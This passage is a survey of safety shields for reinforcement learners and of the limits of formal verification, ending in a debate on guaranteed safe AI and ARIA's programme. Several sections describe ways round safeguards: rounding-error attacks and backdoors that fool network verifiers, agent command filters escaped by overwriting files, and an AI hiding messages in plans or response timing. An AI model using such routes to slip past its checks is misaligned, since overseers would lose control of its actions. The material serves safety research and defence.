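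Könighofer and colleagues list several methods for continuous systems. Niklas Kochdumper and colleagues compute reachable sets with a kind of zonotope and use them to correct unsafe actions. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer use a theorem prover to prove which actions are safe, so they don't need a finite grid. These methods require equations or bounds for the dynamics, as certificates do.

### Objections to shielding

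A shield may block actions that would never have caused harm. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is as permissive as its abstract model of the environment allows. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, the action creates a real chance of a violation whatever the learner does later. A more permissive shield therefore requires better knowledge of the environment. The proof doesn't fully solve the problem, because more detailed models are harder to obtain. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that a restrictive shield can also keep a learner from exploring and so from finding the best policy.

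State explosion is harder to avoid. Bloem and colleagues built shields for a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which part of a chip may send data. Building the shield took 0.1 seconds for a specification with 12 states and 242 seconds for one with 18, and was unfinished after an hour for one with 23. Much of that growth comes from tracking what a faulty design might have been intended to do, which shields for learners don't need. But the games used to build shields for learners also grow quickly with the number of moving objects, as Gordon's model checking did with the number of agents.

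A shield's model can be much smaller than the learner's because it only has to include what matters for safety. A drone's shield, for example, doesn't need to model the destination or the temperature. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods handle environments with billions of states, but they expect some real applications to need far more. Another option is to compute the shield while the agent is running instead of in advance, as in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

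A third objection is that the learner comes to depend on the shield. It never experiences an accident, and if it chooses an unsafe action but receives the reward for the shield's replacement, it has no reason to choose differently. Penalties for corrected actions reduce the problem, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so they keep the shield in place after training. This takes little computation if the shield was built in advance, because each decision requires only looking up the current state. But the engineers then have to maintain the shield and its sensors for as long as they use the policy.

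## What is still guaranteed when the shield itself is learned?

A shield needs some model of which actions are unsafe before learning starts, and Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their approach. Other researchers have tried to learn part of the shield from data. The learned part may be the model that predicts what an action leads to, the judgement of whether a state or action is unsafe, or the fallback policy that picks the action when the shield overrules the learner.

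A learned fallback policy can keep the full guarantee, because a verifier can check it before use. If the model of the environment is learned, a proof covers only that model, and the real environment may behave differently. If the judgement of what is safe is learned, it may be wrong, so even a correctly computed shield may block the wrong behaviour.

### A short program as the shield

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, start with a trained neural controller and the equations of the system it controls. They found that the network verifiers of the time could not prove such a controller safe over an unlimited run, so they search for a much simpler program that behaves like the network and verify that instead.

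Their example is a pendulum that a motor keeps upright. Its angle η and angular velocity ω both start between −20° and 20° and must stay between −90° and 90°. The search runs candidate programs in simulation, compares their actions with the network's, and heavily penalises unsafe states. It found the program

action = −12.05η − 5.87ω.

A constraint solver then searches for a polynomial barrier function, which would prove that the program never leaves a safe set of states, called the inductive invariant. If verification fails, a counterexample-guided loop searches for further programs.

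At run time, the network controls the pendulum as long as its action keeps the next state inside the invariant. Otherwise the program acts. The proof is about the program, but the combination is also safe, because the program can keep the pendulum safe forever from any state in the invariant. In simulations of the pendulum, the program never had to intervene. Across a range of control systems, the shield typically added a few percent to the running time.

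If the equations are right, this guarantee is as strong as that of a shield computed from a safety game. But the shield exists only after training, so it provides no protection while the network learns.

### REVEL: a new proof for each new shield

Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, moved the verifier into the training loop. Their system, REVEL, starts with an engineer's shield and a proof that the shield is safe, and replaces both as the network improves. The verifier never checks the network itself. When Anderson and colleagues tried leading network verifiers on their benchmarks, none verified a network within half an hour.

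REVEL's policy h combines a network f, a shield g, and an invariant φ that proves the shield safe. It also uses a worst-case model, which gives the set of all possible next states for each state and action:

h(s) = f(s) if every possible result of f(s) lies in φ, and g(s) otherwise.

Suppose a robot on a line starts between −0.5 and 0.5, must stay between −1 and 1, and has its goal at 0.7. An action u moves it by u, and a disturbance shifts it by at most 0.1 in either direction. The first shield is g(x) = −0.5x, which moves the robot halfway back to 0. From anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, the next position is between −0.35 and 0.35, so the range from −0.5 to 0.5 is an invariant.

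Now the robot is at 0.4 and the network proposes a step of 0.3. That step could take it anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, which is outside the invariant, so the shield moves the robot back by 0.2 instead, even though the network's step would have been safe. With this shield and invariant, the robot can never reach its goal.

REVEL repeats three steps:

1. **Lift.** It trains a network to imitate the current shield and combines the two. The safety of the combination depends only on the shield and the invariant, so it is safe whatever the network does.
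2. **Update.** It improves the network with ordinary policy gradients. The shield and the invariant stay the same, so every intermediate policy is safe too.
3. **Project.** It looks for a new shield that imitates the improved policy as closely as possible and that the verifier can prove safe.

In the example, the network has learned to head for 0.7. A new shield that imitates it might be g(x) = 0.5(0.7 − x), which halves the distance to 0.7. From anywhere between −0.5 and 0.9, the next position is between 0 and 0.9, so the larger range, −0.5 to 0.9, is an invariant. In the next round, REVEL allows the step of 0.3 from 0.4.

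The shields must be simple enough to verify quickly. REVEL divides the states into regions with flat boundaries and uses one linear formula in each. During projection, it repeatedly splits a region in two, fits a formula to each half, and keeps the split if this brings the shield closer to the network's behaviour. The verifier proves that every formula in a small box of parameter values is safe, and after each gradient step REVEL moves the parameters back into that box. It then computes a new box around the new formula, so it never has to find all the safe shields at once.

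### What the regret bound covers

Anderson and colleagues also analyse how good the shields become. Let J(g) be the expected discounted cost of a shield g, g* the best shield, and T the number of rounds. Their theorem bounds the expected regret, which is the average cost of the shields minus the cost of the best one:

regret = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lζ).

Here σ² is the variance of the gradient estimates, β their bias from sampling, ε the error in the projection step, and L a constant that limits how fast the gradient of the cost can change. The last quantity, ζ, is an upper limit on how often the shield intervenes. When the shield acts, the action doesn't depend on the network, so the network learns nothing from it. More training rounds shrink only 1/T, so some regret may remain however long training lasts.

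The theorem assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which is a strong simplification for neural controllers. The proof also has a gap, because one step bounds an error by a constant that doesn't depend on ζ, and the final formula omits that constant. A more careful version of that step would give a term that shrinks with √ζ, so fewer interventions would still mean a smaller bound. Safety doesn't depend on this theorem, because it follows from the rule for h and the proof of each shield.

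### REVEL on ten tasks

The experiments compared REVEL with two learners that have no shield. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) is an ordinary learning algorithm, to which the experiments added a penalty for violations. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is designed to keep the expected number of violations below a limit. The table gives their average violations per training run and the share of REVEL's training time spent on new shields.

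| Task | Safety rule | DDPG | CPO | REVEL's time on shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mountain-car | Don't go over the left-hand hill | 0 | 3.6 | 74% |
| road | Obey the speed limit | 0 | 0 | 91% |
| road-2d | Obey the speed limit | 113.4 | 70.8 | 95% |
| noisy-road | Obey the speed limit | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 93% |
| noisy-road-2d | Obey the speed limit | 107.4 | 0 | 97% |
| obstacle | Avoid an obstacle beside the route | 12.4 | 1.0 | 87% |
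| obstacle2 | Avoid an obstacle on the route | 96 | 118.6 | 83% |
| pendulum | Limit the angular velocity | 92.4 | 9,906 | 8% |
| acc (cruise control) | Don't hit the car in front | 4 | 673 | 5% |
| car-racing | Avoid the obstacle while circling it | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 79% |

REVEL performed about as well as DDPG, or better, on seven of the ten tasks. It did better than CPO on four and slightly worse on two. It also did better on four tasks than a version of REVEL that kept its first shield throughout, by a wide margin on noisy-road and mountain-car. In the cruise-control task, the version with the fixed shield braked earliest, while REVEL closed the gap faster and braked later without crashing.

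New shields are expensive. On noisy-road-2d, REVEL spent about seven hours on them and 16 minutes on the network.

Anderson and colleagues also tested a weaker guarantee than an invariant suggests, one that rules out violations only within a fixed number of steps from any state in φ. This guarantee depends on worst-case models of each task, and REVEL can't correct a model that leaves something out. They built the models by hand from the task's physics, using straight lines to bound any curved function from above and below.

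### SPICE: safe if the learned model is right

*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) replaces the hand-made model with one that the system learns during training, as CAROL does. Its method, SPICE, uses weakest preconditions, which Edsger Dijkstra developed for ordinary programs. The weakest precondition is the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees a given condition on its output. For example, if a program returns x + 1 and the result must be positive, the weakest precondition is x > −1.

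In SPICE, the "program" is the model of the environment. Take a car with speed v = 0.9 and a speed limit of 1. An acceleration a changes the speed by 0.1a, with an error of up to 0.01 per step. To stay within the limit for two steps, whatever the errors, the accelerations a₀ and a₁ must satisfy

0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1 and 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1.

If the learner proposes a₀ = 1, SPICE picks the closest first action for which some safe second action exists. A car that can brake may accelerate by 0.9 now if it then brakes by at least 0.1. If a₁ can't be negative, the closest safe action is 0.8, the paper's answer. For a more complex model, SPICE uses a linear approximation near the current state, adds a margin for the approximation error, and finds the closest action with a standard optimiser.

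Let δ be the probability that the model's prediction for one step is off by more than the allowed error. Starting from a safe state, the state after i steps is safe with probability at least

(1 − δ)ⁱ,

for any i up to the number of steps SPICE looks ahead. With δ = 0.01 and five steps, this is about 95%. The paper also prints a formula for how large δ may be, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. For 95% safety over five steps, it would accept a model that is wrong on 98% of steps, when the true limit is about 1%.

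The theorem does not cover the first round of training, when SPICE has no model and therefore no shield. Like CAROL's theorem, it assumes that the stated error probability holds in every state.

SPICE's tests used the same ten tasks and included a comparison with a shield based on a neural safety critic, a network that predicts whether an action will eventually lead to a violation. Homanga Bharadhwaj and colleagues proposed this kind of shield in 2021.

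| Task | SPICE | Neural critic | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| mountain-car | 6 | 2,389 | 2,374 |
| road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| road-2d | 41 | 64 | 103 |
| noisy-road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| noisy-road-2d | 31 | 37 | 286 |
| obstacle | 2 | 124 | 708 |
| obstacle2 | 1,861 | 1,773 | 5,592 |
| pendulum | 1,211 | 2,610 | 1,933 |
| acc (cruise control) | 286 | 137 | 684 |
| car-racing | 1,169 | 1,047 | 2,047 |

On average, SPICE had 89% fewer violations than CPO and 73% fewer than the neural critic, though the critic did better on three tasks. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the critic can detect dangers beyond SPICE's short horizon, and that the linear approximation adds error. CPO's violation counts differ widely between the two studies. On noisy-road it had thousands in the first and none in the second, so its results evidently depend heavily on the set-up.

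SPICE still had more than 1,000 violations on each of three tasks, whereas REVEL's proofs ruled out violations on these tasks for the time they covered, provided its hand-made models were correct.

### A shield that learns from accidents

In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) learn a finite automaton of the environment and build the shield by solving a safety game on it. They rebuild the shield regularly as the learner gathers experience.

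The automaton begins as a tree of every sequence of actions and responses observed so far. An algorithm then merges states that seem to behave alike. Suppose a robot crashes when it moves right from a certain cell, and later reaches the same cell by another route. The tree treats the two arrivals as different states. If the algorithm merges them, the shield blocks "right" after both routes, although the robot has crashed only once.

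Merging states too readily would block safe actions, so Waga and colleagues merge two states only if they share a sufficiently long sequence of actions and responses. They also let the learner try any action whose result the automaton doesn't contain, because the learner could hardly explore otherwise. The shield therefore can't prevent an accident unlike any that has happened before.

A run is safe if the learned automaton covers everything the real system can do. This guarantee does not involve probabilities. The automaton reaches that coverage in the limit if the learner eventually tries every action the shield allows and the episodes are long enough to reach every state, but nobody can tell from the theorem whether it has done so yet. The method also assumes that the actions of the learner and the environment together determine the result.

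In seven test tasks, with 30 runs each, dynamic shielding had the fewest episodes with undesired behaviour. Compared with using no shield, it reduced the number of these episodes by about 77% for a simulated racing car, but only from 6,996 to 5,623 on a small grid with a second robot. On that grid, the final controller was safe in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% without a shield. Waga and colleagues suggest that the shield also blocked useful exploration there. The shield added up to two and a half hours to the training time.

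### Simulating futures in a learned model

Finite automata are impractical when the learner sees only images. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) instead uses a world model, a neural network that learns to predict how a game will continue. Human experts still label the unsafe states.

Before each action, the shield simulates m possible futures in the world model. If a large enough share of them stay safe, it allows the learner's action. Otherwise, it switches to a second policy trained to avoid violations regardless of the game's score.

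The aim is for the next n steps to be safe with probability at least 1 − Δ if the learner keeps control. The shield's estimate of this probability is within ε of the true value, with confidence 1 − δ, if

m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ)

and if the world model is accurate enough. For every state, the probabilities that the model and the real environment give to any set of next states may differ by at most ε/n. The shield then requires an estimate of at least 1 − Δ + ε, which leaves room for the error.

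The experiments used m = 512, Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.09, so at least 507 of the 512 futures had to be safe. Solving the formula for δ gives about 0.25, so the theorem gives only 75% confidence in each estimate. With a perfect model, the corresponding theorem would give 99.95%. The theorem for a learned model holds only if the model's probabilities are off by no more than 0.003 over the 30 steps that the shield considered. Training tends to reduce this error but doesn't show that it is within this limit. The simulations covered only 15 of those steps, and neural critics estimated the risk of the rest.

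Even if all these conditions hold, the theorem only covers recognising danger. It doesn't show that the second policy can avoid the danger, because that policy is also learned. A verified fallback, as in REVEL, would supply the missing guarantee, but verifying one requires a model of the dynamics.

The table shows total violations in five Atari games, from one training run per game. DreamerV3 is the underlying learner, and the middle column shows its results with an added penalty for violations.

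| Game | DreamerV3 | With penalty | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

The shield reduced violations in every game, and its best scores about matched or exceeded those of the other two learners. But tens of thousands of violations remained in most games. The earlier Seaquest experiment, where the shield read the submarine's state directly from the simulator, had none, though the rules were not identical. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that there are few guarantees early in training, when every part of the shield is still learning. Newer work includes *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), which uses a model that estimates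 its own uncertainty, and *RECREG* (2026), on safety properties that a finite automaton can check.

### Probabilities in place of yes or no

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, drop the division into safe and unsafe actions. A neural network reads the sensors and gives probabilities for facts such as "there is an obstacle in front". Hand-written rules turn these into a probability that each action is safe. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the action's probability of being safe, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

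new probability of a = P(safe | a) · π(a) / P(safe),

where π(a) is the original probability and P(safe) is the average safety of the original policy.

In their example, a car accelerates with probability 0.5. The network sees an obstacle in front with probability 0.8, and a rule gives a 90% chance of a crash if the car accelerates towards an obstacle. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose all the other actions are completely safe. The policy's average safety is then 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 = 0.64, and the new probability of accelerating is

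0.28 × 0.5 / 0.64 = 0.22.

Average safety rises from 0.64 to 0.84, but the car may still accelerate.

Yang and colleagues prove that this shield never makes a policy less safe. If p is the safety of an action drawn from the original policy, the shield changes average safety from E[p] to E[p²]/E[p], which is at least as high because E[p²] is never smaller than E[p]². However, the proof uses the probabilities from the network and the rules. If the network gives a real obstacle a probability of 0.01, accelerating counts as 99.1% safe and the shield hardly changes the policy.

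The whole calculation is differentiable, so training can also penalize unsafe policies by adding the semantic loss, −log P(safe). Yang and colleagues claim that training converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect in every state, but a noisy sensor can't provide that.

This shield normally considers only the next step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) applies it to options, longer manoeuvres such as "drive to the next junction". An option's safety is the expected product of the safety of its steps, and a neural critic learns this value from experience. If the current step is 90% safe and the critic rates the rest of the manoeuvre 80% safe, its estimate for the two together moves towards 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

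Ascari and colleagues prove that if every option ends within N steps, repeating the exact calculation N times gives a single correct value. The critic therefore has a well-defined target, but the theorem doesn't show that the neural critic reaches it or that any run is safe.

In a simulated city, a learner had 87% fewer violations with a shield whose critic learned during training than without a shield. With a critic trained beforehand, it had almost none. The data for that earlier training also have to come from the environment, so collecting them may cause violations. The tests assumed correct rules and perfect sensors, so they don't show how well the method works when either has errors.

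### Rules for language-model agents

Developers can place a similar filter between a language-model agent and its tools, the programs through which it sends messages or changes files. If ordinary code checks every command against a written rule, and the agent has no other way to act, the code can guarantee that no command the rule forbids gets through. This guarantee doesn't cover the effects of the commands that are allowed, so a filter that blocks the "delete" command doesn't enforce Gordon's "never delete a user's file" if another command can overwrite the file with an empty one. If a second language model judges whether a command is dangerous, tests can measure how often it is wrong, but there is no proof that it will judge the next command correctly.

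## How can a system with a proof still fail?

A filter correctly proved to block "delete" can still let data be destroyed by overwriting, because its specification covers only part of the harm. A system can also fail because its environment behaves in a way the model excludes, because the program that runs differs from the one the verifier analysed, or because the verifier gave a wrong result.

### Certificates for attacked images

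Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that a robustness certificate for an image only bounds the distance to the nearest image that the model answers differently. Attacked images can have certificates too, although users may take a certificate as evidence that nobody has tampered with the image.

Suppose a classifier reduces each photo to a number x and answers "stop sign" if x is above 0 and "speed limit" if it is below. A photo of a stop sign has x = 0.1, so its answer is certified for changes to x smaller than 0.1. An attacker shifts x by 0.3, to −0.2. The classifier now answers "speed limit", and a verifier can prove that any change smaller than 0.2 would leave this answer the same. The proof is correct even though the answer is wrong, and the attacked photo has a larger certified range than the original. Attacked images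 may have small certified ranges more often, because they tend to lie near the border between classes, but Cullen and colleagues point out that no theory supports using range size to detect attacks.

A certificate also covers only changes that are small by one particular measure. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image, which consists of 3,072 values between 0 and 1, has a certificate for every change with a straight-line length below 0.5. Changing every value by δ gives a length of δ√3,072, or about 55δ, so the certificate no longer applies once δ exceeds 0.009, or about 2.3/255. Rotating the image would probably also exceed the limit.

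A certificate is more useful if the attacker has a known limit. If nobody can shift the input x by more than 0.15, a photo that arrives with a certified range of 0.2 would have received the same answer before any tampering. That answer may still be wrong, and the proof does not enforce the limit. An attacker who can see the certificates learns which changes are too small to work, so Cullen and colleagues would show the certificates only to trusted users.

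They consider the reply that any gain in robustness is still a gain in security. They answer that users who believe they have a guarantee may neglect other defences. This prediction is plausible, but they offer no measurements of users' behaviour. Their point about attacked images doesn't depend on the prediction.

### When the environment leaves the model

In the REVEL example, the second shield moved the robot from x to 0.5x + 0.35 and kept it between −0.5 and 0.9, as long as no disturbance exceeded 0.1. But if someone bumps the robot by 0.3 when it is at 0.9, the shield's move to 0.8 plus the bump puts it at 1.1, past its limit of 1.

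Engineers often add a run-time monitor, which compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to a cautious fallback when they don't match. Suppose the bump comes when the robot is at 0.5. The model predicts a position between 0.5 and 0.7, but the monitor observes 0.9. The robot is still within its limits, so the fallback can stop it. If the robot is already at 0.9 when the bump comes, the accident happens before the monitor can switch to the fallback.

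The spacecraft arm that had to grasp debris is a real example of the gap, because the physical testbed had limits that the simulation had not revealed. Farrell and colleagues also describe an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables. Its engineers only partly know how it will move, since it faces ocean currents, has no GPS, and relies on sonar and infrequent updates. They verified the networks that interpret the sonar images and some aspects of the whole control loop. Because the environment is uncertain, they also compute the states the vehicle could reach during the mission instead of relying only on a proof made beforehand.

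Many proofs about machines don't model the environment. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) discusses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the verification tool PropCheck to rule out certain internal faults in the landing software. Their proof did not cover the physical landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk in one analysis. Perfect software would therefore have lowered the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

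### Attacks that exploit rounding

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, and this can invalidate a proof that assumes exact arithmetic. Suppose a program calculates 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000. The exact answer is 1, but in single precision, a common number format for neural networks, 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000, so working from left to right gives 0. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives the correct answer. Software libraries add up the terms of a network layer in different orders, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

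Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned these differences into an attack on MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory. They used small image classifiers trained to resist attacks, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They took an image that MIPVerify had certified and darkened it until MIPVerify only just certified it.
2. They searched the allowed changes for the one that brought the network closest to a different answer.
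3. They added random changes of at most two ten-millionths at a time and kept those that moved the network closer still, until rounding errors changed the answer.

They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of computing the convolutional layers in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. The table gives the number of images for which they disproved MIPVerify's verdict.

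| Method of computation | MNIST, out of 32 | CIFAR-10, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, most often with the Winograd method, which is faster but makes larger rounding errors. Jia and Rinard deliberately moved the images to the edge of what MIPVerify would certify, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of ordinary certificates are false. But an attacker who can choose the input can also move it to that edge.

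Less precise verifiers have some protection against rounding errors. CROWN, which uses linear bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the darkened ones, so its imprecision left a margin for rounding. Jia and Rinard defeated it by designing the network themselves. They placed one ReLU unit exactly at the point where it should never become active, and CROWN certified that it never would. Rounding errors activated the unit under all five methods and changed the network's answer. Someone who relies on a verifier to vet a network downloaded from a stranger could be deceived this way. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues showed that a designer can also use rounding errors to hide a backdoor from a complete verifier.

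Jia and Rinard argue that verifying changes of up to 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999 is not a sound fix, because a network can amplify a rounding error by any amount. A verifier can instead round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but its bounds must then allow for the errors of the particular software and hardware that will run the network. Another option is to restrict the network to coarse values. If every correct output is a multiple of 0.01 and rounding errors stay below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple removes them. Researchers know less about how to train such networks to be robust.

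The problem remains even when a verifier handles its own rounding perfectly. *TorchLean*, described below, cites 2025 work by Szász and colleagues, who argue that a sound proof about a network computed with exact numbers doesn't automatically apply to the deployed network. In the example above, a verifier could correctly prove that the exact result is 1 while the deployed program returns 0.

### One definition for running and proving

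Exporting a network can also make its two versions differ. Developers usually export a trained network to another format before verifying it, and some export tools record only the operations from one run. The earlier program sets z = x + 10 if y ≤ 1 and z = x − 5 otherwise, and z must not exceed 1. If y is above 1 in the recorded run, the exported version contains only z = x − 5. A verifier can prove that version safe, although the original program is unsafe whenever y ≤ 1. Programming errors, such as padding an image differently, can also mean that a valid proof applies to the wrong calculation.

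*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by defining the network once in Lean 4, a programming language and theorem prover. It turns a supported network into a graph of basic operations with a precise mathematical meaning, and can evaluate that graph with exact real numbers, 32-bit rounded numbers, or intervals and linear bounds. Developers can therefore run, train and verify the network without rewriting it for each purpose. Lean also rejects a network before it runs if its layers have incompatible shapes.

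Developers can still use outside verifiers such as CROWN, but Lean checks the resulting certificates against the shared graph. George and colleagues also proved that their software's method of calculating gradients is correct for supported networks, provided that each basic operation's derivative rule is correct.

TorchLean can use fast graphics-card routines, but George and colleagues treat these as outside components and don't verify them. The shared definition removes errors from exporting and rewriting, but a network that runs on a graphics card may still round differently from the one in the proof.

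### Why nobody verifies a language model this way

Kimi K2, an open language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is more than 7,000 times as many as VGG-16, the image classifier from the 2022 verification benchmarks. Cullen and colleagues consider bound propagation infeasible for complex architectures or high-dimensional data because it takes too much time and memory.

Image classifiers and language models differ even more in the properties to be verified than in size. For an image classifier, "the score for 'cat' stays highest when this pixel changes" is an inequality between outputs, but nobody knows how to write "this answer won't help anyone build a weapon" as an inequality between a language model's word probabilities. A verifier that could handle a trillion parameters would still have no suitable property to check.

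Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of formal guarantees for advanced AI, has called the weights of large models completely intractable to reason about. Ammann, who defends such guarantees, largely agrees with him on this point (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2025). The approach she defends tries to verify what the AI system proposes to do rather than the system itself.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

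Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of methods meant to provide "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". Each method has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the outside world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the outputs meet the specification according to the world model.

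An AI system might, for example, propose a schedule for an electricity grid. The world model would describe the possible levels of demand and equipment faults, and the specification might limit the chance of an overload to one in 1,000. A gatekeeper, which resembles a shield, would let the schedule take effect only if the verifier had proved that it met that limit. Steve Omohundro, a co-author, suggests that the AI system should supply the proof along with the plan, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

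Ammann, another co-author, gives the main argument for this effort, which is that testers can't try every input or future environment, so tests can't provide a rigorous limit on risk. Society already demands high safety standards for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and she thinks developers of sufficiently capable AI systems should have to meet similar ones. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark goes further and argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal.

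A capable AI system might hide a harmful message in a plan that meets the specification. Ammann proposes also requiring a proof that the plan is the only correct solution. The system can then only give that solution or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. This works only for tasks with a unique solution, though designers could relax the requirement by limiting how many solutions the system may choose from. A commenter on her post pointed out that the system might also send signals through the time it takes to answer.

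### Can anyone write a good enough world model?

Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that the best we can expect for the physical world is guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. His main evidence is self-driving cars. Companies have spent millions of dollars on making them safe and formally verify parts of the software, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

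Ammann replies that a model can be sound without being exact. "The temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true of a machine even if nobody can predict its temperature. Such a model doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions, a requirement Dickson regards as a separate obstacle. This is over-approximation again, and the model may allow so many possibilities that every useful action looks unsafe. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can build models of the real world that are both sound and precise enough to be useful.

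Dickson and Agustin Martinez Suñe also disagree about what counts as a guarantee. Dickson takes the proposal to promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can itself involve probabilities, so the aim is to limit risk. A proved limit of 1% is stronger than an estimate of 1%, but it holds only within the model. If there is also a 5% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, the total risk could be as high as 6%. Even a proof of zero risk within the model would lower this only to 5%. Nobody can prove the 5% figure within the model, so it has to come from experiments and judgement.

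Ammann proposes handling errors in the model by combining the proof with run-time monitoring. In a design called the black-box simplex architecture, an advanced controller may act only while a simpler backup controller could still bring the system back to safety. The verifier then only has to check a couple of steps ahead. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but says it would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. That is a fair objection to the word "guaranteed", but both parts are still worth keeping, because the proof depends on the model and the monitor can detect when the model is wrong.

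### Can anyone specify harm?

The sharpest disagreement is over Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for DNA-making machines that provably cannot produce dangerous sequences. Dickson replies that predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating the virus and an entire human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says the proposal would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

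Ammann would check a narrower property, whether any viral protein can help the virus enter a human cell. A verifier could compare each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells, which requires modelling only a tiny patch of the cell's surface. If no pair allows entry, the virus can't infect anyone. She acknowledges that this test is beyond current capabilities and would also block some useful gene therapies.

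This is a good answer to the claim that only a full simulation would do. But it replaces "harmless" with "unable to enter cells by itself", which doesn't cover another case Dickson mentions, DNA that someone inserts directly into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Omohundro says he and Tegmark proposed that a biosafety board approve a list of sequences and that the machine provably reject everything else. He says they never meant the system to work out which sequences are safe. It is much easier to verify that a machine rejects unlisted sequences, and this leaves the judgement about harm to the board.

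The two sides disagree less about language. Dickson doubts that anyone can define misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead out of context. Ammann agrees that formally specifying safety for chatbots seems intractable. She recommends the approach for areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite these narrow areas to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite advanced AI in general to argue that they are necessary. Ammann replies that many narrow applications could together provide broad coverage, and that secure infrastructure would limit the damage from a rogue AI system or a criminal. Another commenter asked what share of economically valuable work would qualify, but Ammann's post gives no estimate.

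### What ARIA changed

The largest test of these ideas discussed here is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it, and Ammann now directs it. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. Another aim was to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers.

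In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for its Safeguarded AI programme because ordinary frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) reports that the programme moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

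Its first focus is cybersecurity, and Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall as a demonstration. About a decade ago, HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, showed that verified software can be meaningfully more secure. That work took a lot of expert labour, which AI might now reduce.

These changes give each side some support. Dickson had predicted that AI wouldn't help enough with formal methods until it was too late, and Dalrymple's decision reflects much faster progress than he had planned for. But Dickson's doubts were mainly about modelling and specification, and he already accepted that AI would help find proofs. The programme is also moving towards software, where Dickson expects formal verification to be useful because a program has a much more precise definition than a human body or a city street.

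Hatfield-Dodds also supports verified software, but he doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Others in the discussion replied that better computer security would make powerful models harder to steal. In early 2025, Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. The 2026 plan mainly sets out aims for the tools and their applications, so it doesn't meet that request.

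### Who checks the proof?

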